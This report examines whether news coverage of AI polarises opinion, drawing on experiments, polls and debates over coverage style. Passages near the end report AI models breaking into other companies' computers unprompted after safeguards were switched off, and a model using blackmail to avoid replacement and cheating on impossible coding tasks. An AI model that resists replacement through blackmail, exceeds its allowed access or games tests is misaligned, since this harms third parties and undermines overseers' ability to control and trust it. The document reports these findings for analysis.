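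About 3,300 participants read nothing, and the others read one of three short statements, each by an invented politician. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, and wanted policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and wanted policies to protect workers. The third called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and wanted both kinds of policy.

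The statements changed opinions in the expected directions. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer. But people who read any statement, even the optimistic one, were slightly more likely to support redistribution. For some policies, raising the subject may affect opinion about as much as what the politician says about it.

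Battiston and colleagues then offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the three statements. People could also sign none. The first row of the table shows the choices of people who had read nothing, and the other rows show how each statement changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition | No petition |
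|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 16% | 17% | 55% |
| Optimistic | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Balanced | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 | +3.5 |
| Pessimistic | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The researchers conclude that political statements about AI reduce polarisation, because fewer people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition. The drop came almost entirely from the optimistic and balanced statements. Without a statement, 29 per cent of people chose one of these two extreme petitions. That fell to about 25 per cent after the optimistic statement and 24 per cent after the balanced one, but stayed at 29 per cent after the pessimistic one. The pessimistic statement's result still counts against the polarisation claim, which predicts that such a statement would increase support for the extreme petitions.

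Most of the people who abandoned the extreme petitions signed nothing instead of moving to the balanced one, so a critic could fairly say that they were losing interest rather than coming together. The balanced petition may also have benefited from looking respectable. When the researchers later asked people how they felt about the three petitions, they associated the balanced one most with happiness and political correctness, and least with anger and fear.

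The statements did increase polarisation among people over 65, people who disliked technology, people outside work and education, and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic statement raised support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points and reduced the share who signed nothing by 6.7 points. An average over the whole public can therefore hide a strong reaction in one group, and newspapers have many older readers. However, when researchers divide a sample in many ways, some groups will stand out by chance, so any one of these results may be unreliable.

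Political ideology made no significant difference. In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, people with different values drew opposite conclusions from the same text. The two studies measured values and ideology differently and were nearly 16 years apart, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But in late 2024, at least, people on the left and right seem to have responded similarly to the same words about AI's effect on jobs.

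The researchers also found that the statements mostly weakened people's initial beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic.

If readers usually see both optimistic and pessimistic stories, their opinions should move closer together. If optimists read only optimistic stories and pessimists only pessimistic ones, few would change their minds, and the gap between the two groups would stay about the same. On this evidence, one-sided reading is more likely to keep people from moderating their views than to make them more extreme.

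### Would warnings of extinction make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 and concluded that talking about extinction from AI is a poor way to win support. They are campaigners as well as researchers. They believe the danger of extinction is real and were looking for messages that would lead the public to demand stronger regulation.

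The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three messages on each. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. After 15 rounds, the researchers could rank the messages. Forcing people to choose avoids the usual problem that they describe every danger as very important.

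Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of the public. It ranked slightly higher among people aged 18 to 24, in fourth place.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can much more easily imagine a teenager confiding in a chatbot than a superintelligence taking over the world. These explanations are plausible, but the message test doesn't show which, if any, is correct.

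The campaigners are unlikely to have rigged the test against extinction, because they had no obvious reason to want their own greatest fear to come last. But they had already argued from earlier research that concrete harms were the better subject, and they wrote the messages themselves. A different writer might have produced better messages about extinction. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. This happened to mental health, where people strongly disliked a message that began "AI was a good therapist".

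A ranking also shows only which messages do better than the others, so all 18 could have moved people, or none. People are poor judges of what would make them act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent of the sample signed it when they got a link at the end of the survey.

That experiment also gives a reason to doubt the theme that came first in the message test. The pessimistic politician's statement was about exactly that danger, yet people who read it were no more willing to sign a petition than people who had read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed something similar in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing them as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

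Less than a year after the message test, Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction drew a huge audience and a quick response from American politicians. People can look at a frightening post without acting on it, so this doesn't refute the test. But by then AI systems had broken into real companies, which made the danger less abstract. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people respond to what they can picture, warnings about losing control of AI should have become more effective after that summer, and the October 2025 test may underestimate their effect.

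The message test matters to the polarisation claim mainly because it suggests that extinction stories have a limited effect. Stories that most people don't find compelling are unlikely to drive them to opposite extremes. But the test did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, or whether the people who picked extinction as the least compelling message thought worse of those who take it seriously.

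### What the averages leave open

The AI experiments mostly report averages, which can't show whether people have polarised. Suppose 100 people read the extinction headlines and their average rating of the danger rises by 0.28 points, as in the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. All 100 may have become slightly more worried, or 28 may have moved up by a whole point while the other 72 didn't change. In the second case, the headlines widened the differences in opinion if those 28 were already among the most worried, and narrowed them if they were among the least worried. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could check what happened.

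According to psychological research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite for one of the explanations in the message test, reminders of death make people defend the worldview they already hold. If that applies to AI, a headline about extinction should make worried readers more worried and sceptical readers more dismissive. The average opinion might hardly move, and researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that the headline had no effect.

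The texts that participants read also differed from the coverage critics complain about, which mixes catastrophe and utopia. Hoes and Gilardi showed each person only one kind of headline, and their positive headlines described useful things AI can do rather than promising to free everyone from work and illness. The balanced statement in the jobs experiment did combine hopes and fears, but it came from one calm politician rather than from a heated argument between someone predicting doom and someone promoting AI.

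None of the AI experiments measured perceived polarisation (how far apart people thought the two sides were) or affective polarisation (how they felt about those who disagreed). In their follow-up survey, Battiston and colleagues asked which petition would get the most signatures, and people thought the balanced and pessimistic ones far more likely to come first than the optimistic one. This measured how popular people thought each view was, but not how extreme they thought its supporters were. Conflict coverage increased both perceived and affective polarisation in the American study of political news, so the critics' case is probably strongest here. A person who follows the AI debate may keep a fairly moderate opinion while coming to believe that everyone else is either a fanatic or an uncritical supporter of the industry, and a survey that asks only how dangerous AI is would not detect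 that change.

### One article, read on request

These experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes of reading. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again a couple of months later, they found no detectable effect of the three statements on policy preferences. A lot had happened in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. With about 750 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a lasting change of a few percentage points. Still, people most likely forgot what they had read.

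Even if people forget a single article, Levendusky and Malhotra point out that they normally see many stories about polarisation, from several sources. In their experiment, 39 per cent of those who read the divided article said they saw such stories often or all the time, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the moderate one. Repetition could turn a small effect into a large one, or it could weaken the effect if people get used to alarming stories and stop reacting to them. Researchers can't find out which happens from a ten-minute experiment, but they could by following the same readers for a year.

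Experiments also make people read more carefully than they would at home. In the jobs experiment, participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Some gave up at that point, especially younger and less educated participants. The effects were about twice as large among participants who made few mistakes. Many people only glance at a headline on their phone, and they may react more like the careless participants, if they react at all.

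Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read. Researchers who assign articles at random can be confident that the article caused the change in opinion, but they can't tell who would have chosen to read it. The optimists who reacted most to a gloomy statement about jobs might never have clicked on one. People who click on articles about the end of the world may already be so worried that another article makes no difference, or so interested in the subject that they also read the replies.

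In the follow-up survey by Battiston and colleagues, only about 40 per cent of participants said they had read even one article or blog post on AI or automation, although they had recently answered a long questionnaire on the subject. The other 60 per cent may have got their ideas from television, friends or work, but newspaper articles can't have done much to polarise people who didn't read them.

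## Has the public split into opposing camps over AI?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and many of the worried also expect benefits, so the public has not split into one camp that fears AI and another that loves it. But a political gap has opened since 2023. Liberals have become much more likely to worry that AI will end humanity, while the share of conservatives who worry about this has stayed about the same. The polls suggest, but can't prove, that the gap has more to do with attitudes to the Trump administration and technology companies than with news coverage.

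### Three patterns to look for

If AI news has affected everyone in the same way, worry should have risen by about the same amount in every political group. If it has pushed opinions towards both extremes, polls should find more people who are very worried, more who are enthusiastic or not worried at all, and fewer in between. If political groups have moved apart, the gap between their average levels of worry should have grown.

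More than one of these can happen at once. To tell them apart, pollsters have to repeat the same question, because wording greatly affects the answers. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Eleven days later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how much they worried about AI's negative effects, and about 72 per cent worried little or not at all. Both results can be right, because someone may be concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up and not think about it again for months.

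### More worry and less excitement

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
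| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The concerned group grew while the excited group halved, so the public did not spread towards both ends. Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and opinion has barely moved since. But the latest of these surveys ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

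Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, which is about where it was in 2023 (40 per cent). A majority, 52 per cent, think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9 per cent think it does more good.

Fear of extinction also fell before it rose. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question on 20 November 2023, 43 per cent were concerned, slightly fewer than in April. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the 22-word statement on extinction had both made headlines between the two polls. The share who were very concerned hardly changed, and the share not concerned at all rose from 17 to 23 per cent. By the end of 2024, 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The first wave of alarming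 coverage therefore left no lasting increase in this fear.

The best evidence for a spread towards both ends is a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adults, run from 31 March to 2 April. Asked about AI's effects on society, 31 per cent expected positive effects, 46 per cent expected negative ones and only 17 per cent chose "neither". The critics would expect this dip in the middle, but the extremes were mostly pessimistic, with 24 per cent expecting very negative effects and only 8 per cent very positive ones. When people were asked about their own lives, the dip disappeared and "neither" became the most common answer. One poll also can't show whether the dip is new.

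### Hopes and fears in the same person

Most American adults see both risks and benefits in AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and asked about risks and benefits separately. About 86 per cent rated AI at least somewhat risky for society, and 75 per cent rated it at least somewhat beneficial. Because these figures add up to 161 per cent, at least 61 per cent of respondents must have given both answers.

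Some of them may have had no strong opinion, since "somewhat" is an easy answer for anyone who hasn't thought about the question. But people also agreed with both hopeful and wary statements about AI. About 66 per cent agreed that AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59 per cent agreed that it would cross boundaries that nobody should cross. At least a quarter must have agreed with both.

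The YouGov poll from spring 2026 let people choose as many feelings about AI as they liked, and they chose nearly three on average. "Cautious" came first with 54 per cent, followed by "concerned" with 47 per cent. "Curious" got 31 per cent, and "hopeful" and "scared" got 23 per cent each.

People who fear AI don't necessarily avoid it. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and is deeply concerned about its effect on children. An article that presented her only as a supporter or an opponent of AI would leave out part of her view.

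### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent, which left a 17-point gap where there had been a three-point gap in the other direction.

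This is issue polarisation, because the two groups' averages have moved apart. One group became more afraid while conservatives ended up where they began, which differs from the polarisation critics usually describe, in which each side moves to its own extreme. Conservatives' fear may have fallen and risen again in between, since the national figure dropped so much in 2024.

In 2023, about 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. Eom and colleagues also found almost no difference between the parties that October, and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and decision-making, likewise found that political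 alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. These findings were probably right at the time, but the parties were level partly because Democrats were becoming more worried while Republicans were becoming less so. If both trends continued, Democrats would soon be the more worried party.

Several polls from 2026 found a gap. In March, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, conducted from 29 May to 1 June, asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that compared Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another Economist poll, which asked how serious AI's risks were. Labow's *Most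 adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that asked 2,140 adults about the speed of development.

| Date | Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| October 2025 | AI is a high risk to society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
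| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| 29 May – 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, so the last three polls came after his warning. It is unclear whether YouGov's September poll of liberals and conservatives came before or after it. The gap predates his resignation, because the March poll had already found one.

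The table probably exaggerates how quickly the parties separated, because the questions differ. Republicans who chose a milder answer than "very serious" may still be worried. On the two most similar questions, which are about speed, the gap between the parties grew from five points to 22. The Democratic figure rose by five points and the Republican figure fell by 12, so Republicans accounted for most of the change, unlike in YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives. However, different pollsters ran the two polls, and some of the change may come from their methods.

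Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the resignation. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent thought the opposite. These figures had changed little since March, so three weeks of news about extinction had apparently not altered how most people expected AI to affect them personally.

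### Agreement on what to do

Republican and Democratic voters disagree much less about AI policy than about the politicians in charge of it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, found that 40 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. In the same poll, 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation.

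Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eighty-six per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Thirty per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

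Judging by these answers, the public is not divided between banning AI and racing ahead. The most popular position in the Quinnipiac poll is close to cautious development, one of the middle positions that critics say the news neglects.

Agreement between the parties weakens when a question mentions a drawback that matters more to one of them. The Politico poll found that 48 per cent of Americans thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Fifty-eight per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters supported a pause. But Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that people were split on whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind other countries. Trump voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

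AP-NORC found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans cared more about competition with other countries. Opinions on regulation may also depend less on ideology than these party figures suggest. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statistical analysis of 14,239 survey observations, found that people's perception of AI's risk predicted their views on regulation much better than their left-right position did.

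### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans were more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Worry has been growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published during the warnings of September 2026.

Neither finding shows whether left and right have moved apart in those countries. Coxon's warning and the break-ins were also news in Britain, so if British voters on the left and right became more worried together, American politics would be a more likely cause of the American gap than the news stories. The nearest evidence is the jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which ideology made no significant difference to how people in the United States, Germany and Italy responded to statements about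 AI. But the experiment was run in late 2024, before the gap appeared in American polls.

### Why did the gap open?

News coverage alone is a weak explanation. Until 2024, right-wing American outlets seem to have covered existential risk somewhat more than left-wing ones did, which should have worried conservatives more. Left-wing outlets may have overtaken them since, but in September 2026 the same warnings led the news almost everywhere. If frightening stories were enough to make people worry, conservatives should have become more worried along with liberals.

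A better explanation is that people trust AI more when their own party is in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, this had changed to 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Opinions of AI companies changed in a similar way. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats doubted that companies would use AI responsibly. Two years later, 53 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats did. The national figure was still 59 per cent, so a newspaper that reported only that figure would have missed the change within each party.

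The Washington Times (2026) describes the same divergence in a poll on corporate reputations and links it to the new administration, which has favoured deregulation and the expansion of AI. This explanation also accounts for the earlier figures, since Republicans worried more about AI while a Democrat was president.

The timing of the polls also fits the idea that Democrats came to see AI as more dangerous because they didn't trust those who were supposed to control it. Pew found in March 2025 that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, and three months later the parties were still equally concerned about AI itself. Distrust of the people in charge seems to have divided the parties before fear of the technology did, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Republicans have become less trusting of the industry too,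 with Gallup finding that their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

Politicians may also influence their supporters directly, but any such influence from Trump has been limited. He has dismissed warnings about existential risk and argued that a slowdown would help China. Other Republicans, such as Ted Cruz, were alarmed, and 60 per cent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

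Voters don't see either party as having a clear position on AI for its supporters to follow. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small advantage. In April, Fox News (2026) had found Democrats ahead, but within the margin of error.

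Fear of losing jobs explains the general unease about AI much better than it explains the gap between the parties. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and AP-NORC found that both parties wanted the government to protect workers. Data centres may explain the gap better, because Democrats care more about AI's environmental harm. People who resent a data centre could plausibly give gloomier answers to every question about AI, including one about extinction, but these polls don't test that.

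The hacks of summer 2026 may well have widened the divergence, but they can't have started it, since there was already a gap in March. The Argument, an American magazine, discussed how quickly opinion can move once a theoretical danger becomes real, and compared AI with abortion. Polls had not shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Everyone had the same facts about the hacks, but a Democrat who already distrusted AI companies could take them as confirmation, while a Republican who trusted the administration could see a problem that the government had under control. Readers in the nanotechnology experiment split over the same text in much this way.

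Nearly everyone learned about the hacks, Trump's remarks and Coxon's resignation from the news or social media, so news coverage plays a part in all these explanations. The polarisation claim depends on whether calmer reporting of the same events would have produced a smaller gap, and no opinion poll can show that.

### How to test the explanations

An experiment could separate the effect of reporting style from that of political cues. Researchers would give liberals and conservatives a factual account of one of the break-ins, randomly varying whether it included a row between an AI executive and a critic and whether it mentioned that Trump had dismissed the danger. If the row alone made the two groups' fears diverge, conflict-driven reporting would be partly to blame. If their fears diverged only when the article mentioned Trump, the political cue would be the cause. Another version could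 mention that Cruz was frightened, to test whether a Republican could make conservatives more worried.

The researchers could also test the effect of repeated coverage by paying a randomly chosen group of participants to read AI news for several months, and interviewing all participants before and after. The interviews should cover what each side thinks of the other, which none of these polls did.

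For September 2026, the best available substitute is to question the same people again. Pew and AP-NORC both draw their samples from panels whose members answer surveys repeatedly. If enough members answered the same AI questions before and after the break-ins, researchers could see who became more worried and whether those people already distrusted the government and the companies.

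## What would better coverage look like, and does it work?

Critics and journalists have proposed several ways to improve AI coverage, from avoiding certain words to training more reporters. Some of these methods have worked in experiments, but nearly all the experiments were about other subjects, such as vaccines or climate change. The best-supported method is to tell readers what share of experts hold each view. That is harder for AI than for subjects on which nearly all experts agree.

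| Proposal | What journalists would do | Tested on readers? | Tested with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer wording | Stop describing software in human terms | Yes, for trust in products | Yes, but with product descriptions, not news |
| Checklists | Check claims against a list of common mistakes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Weight-of-evidence reporting | Say where most experts stand | Yes, on vaccines and climate change | Apparently not |
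| Complicating the narratives | Show more than two sides and explore people's motives | Partly, in conversations about moral issues | Apparently not |
| Solutions journalism | Report on responses to a problem and their results | Yes, on social problems | Apparently not |
| Specialist training | Teach reporters and editors how AI works | Apparently not | Apparently not |

### Should reporters write that AI "thinks"?

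On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Associated Press (AP) posted a reminder from its Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. The AP began, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," and told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. In *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, Landymore (2026) described the angry replies from people in the industry.

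Most of the advice was old. When AP first added guidance on covering AI, it told journalists not to attribute human characteristics to the technology, according to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. A softer version in the topical guide *AI* acknowledged that these systems "can respond in ways that give the impression" of having thoughts and feelings. The September post left out that acknowledgment and also denied that AI wants or understands anything.

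AP suggests that reporters instead describe what a system does and how well it works, and identify who made it and whom it might affect. Anika Collier Navaroli recommended this approach in *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in October. She compared the AI models that broke into other companies' systems to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli's main worry is that describing AI in human terms helps companies avoid responsibility for flaws they built into their products.

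She also advises reporters to ask experts, including colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science and critical scholars such as Emily Bender and Eryk Salvaggio. Asking someone technical is sound advice. But Bender and Salvaggio both take a side in the dispute over what AI is, so a reporter who consulted only them would get a one-sided account.

Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, in Cybernetic Forests, shows that dropping the word "rogue" lets a reporter describe the human decisions that a headline about a rogue AI leaves out. Salvaggio mentions the disabled safeguards and the route to the internet that Melanie Mitchell also pointed out. OpenAI had also set its models 898 hacking puzzles, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved puzzles made up 93 per cent of those the models discussed.

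Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, go further than AP. In Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, they argue that human terms oversell products, encourage misplaced trust and hide the people responsible. They followed this in June with a list of replacements, Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. These are some of them:

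| Common wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Goal | Success condition |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

Bender and Inie admit that some replacements are clunky, and say a little effort may make people think about what the technology does. "The students used ChatGPT" is as easy to read as the original and makes it clearer who did the work. Other replacements lose information. "Undesirable output" covers an insult or a dull poem as well as an invented fact, so it is less specific than "hallucination". The replacement for "AI agent" isn't neutral, since Bender and Inie say they like its "suitably gross acronym". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush,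 2026) reports that AP's new entry on "AI agent" advises reporters to explain what the agent is for.

### What the wording rule can hide

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes something that can solve a Millennium Prize problem by itself. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that AP's own film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He said people use such words all the time without meaning them literally.

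All three work for companies that benefit when AI sounds impressive, but that doesn't make them wrong. AP's four verbs also raise different questions. Feeling is a matter of experience, which nobody knows how to measure in a machine. "Understand" often just means being able to explain something and use it correctly, and by that standard some AI systems understand a good deal of mathematics. AP could have avoided the argument by telling reporters not to state as fact either that AI has a mind or that it doesn't.

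A more practical objection is that reporters who avoid all psychological words may fail to describe what a system does. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the patterns of activity inside the model that went with each emotion, then strengthened or weakened some of them to see what changed.

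In one set of tests, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned an executive's secret. An early version of the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the model's "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, while strengthening its "calm" pattern made it less common. The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its writing sounded composed. Anthropic says this doesn't show that the model feels anything, but argues that people who refuse to use words like "desperate" are likely to miss important behaviour.

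Bender and Inie make a good reply by quoting a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that researchers fooled themselves by naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Anthropic's researchers could be making the same mistake by labelling a pattern "desperate".

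But their experiment comes close to the test McDermott wanted. If they had called the pattern G0034, strengthening it would still have produced more blackmail, and the pattern would still have become active when the model kept failing at a task. The name helps people predict when the pattern will appear, whether or not the model experiences anything. A reporter can follow AP's rule by writing that researchers strengthened "a pattern linked to desperation", but omitting desperation altogether would leave out the finding.

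For incidents such as the break-ins, the rule causes less trouble. Compare three ways to describe the attack on Hugging Face:

- A rogue AI escaped and attacked another company.
- Software that OpenAI was running produced commands that opened another company's computers.
- OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards and set them some apparently impossible tasks. Without instructions to do so, they broke into another company's computers.

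The sentence about a rogue AI leaves out OpenAI's decisions. The one about software producing commands leaves out the equally important fact, which Salvaggio acknowledges, that nobody told the models to hack Hugging Face. The last version is slightly longer, but it includes both and doesn't claim that the models thought or wanted anything.

### Does different wording change readers' minds?

Describing AI in human terms is common, so if it misleads people, it could mislead many of them. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, found some human description of AI in 88 per cent of the news articles they examined and in 74 per cent of research abstracts from a leading conference. Reporters may therefore be copying scientists. The percentages also depend on what counts as human description. Bender and Inie object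 even to the words "artificial intelligence", and by that standard almost every article about AI would count.

Bender and Inie say that such language oversells the abilities of AI products, while Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that it can exaggerate the threat. If both claims are right, plainer wording would weaken both the utopian and the catastrophic stories about AI.

There is limited evidence that avoiding words that make AI sound human changes how people see it. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". But in an experiment they published with two colleagues in 2024, more than 900 people read descriptions of invented AI products, with or without words that made the products sound human. Overall, those words made no difference to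 how much people trusted the products. The kind of product seemed to matter more.

That result doesn't show that wording never matters, because the study tested product descriptions rather than news stories and measured trust rather than fear. A journalist who writes that a system "wants" something might make readers more afraid of it without making them trust it more. Changing a few words may still be worthwhile for accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce polarisation much.

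### Eighteen mistakes to avoid

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", offered reporters a broader set of checks in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, published in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. They examined more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times and two technology sites, and sorted the mistakes into four groups: misleading comparisons with humans, exaggerated or false claims, too much reliance on people with something to sell, and neglect of limitations.

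*Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*, a report by the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, lists the most frequent problems in AI coverage: attributing agency to AI, using pictures of robots, exaggerating, copying phrases from press releases, and leaving out or playing down limitations.

The New York Times article that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised most heavily was about Bakpax, a program for marking homework that shut down in 2022. They found 19 problems in the 1,500-word article. Nearly all the sources worked for the company. The reporter also wrote that the program taught itself how to score, when it only compared pupils' answers with correct ones that people had entered. A CNN article about medical diagnosis included an expert's warning that the real story was the poor quality of the research on AI, but only at the end.

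A reporter can use the checklist in minutes, and most of it applies equally well to predictions of doom. Pitfall 11 is treating company researchers as neutral, and pitfall 17 is printing performance figures without explaining how they were calculated. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent, an interviewer with both pitfalls in mind would have asked what the number was based on and whether Anthropic stood to gain from it.

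Kapoor and Narayanan designed their list of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism to catch hype, and none of the pitfalls is about conflict, false balance or catastrophe. They added in the blog post that introduced the list, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, that talk of AI wiping out humanity overshadows present problems such as bias. In later experiments with headlines, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect among readers.

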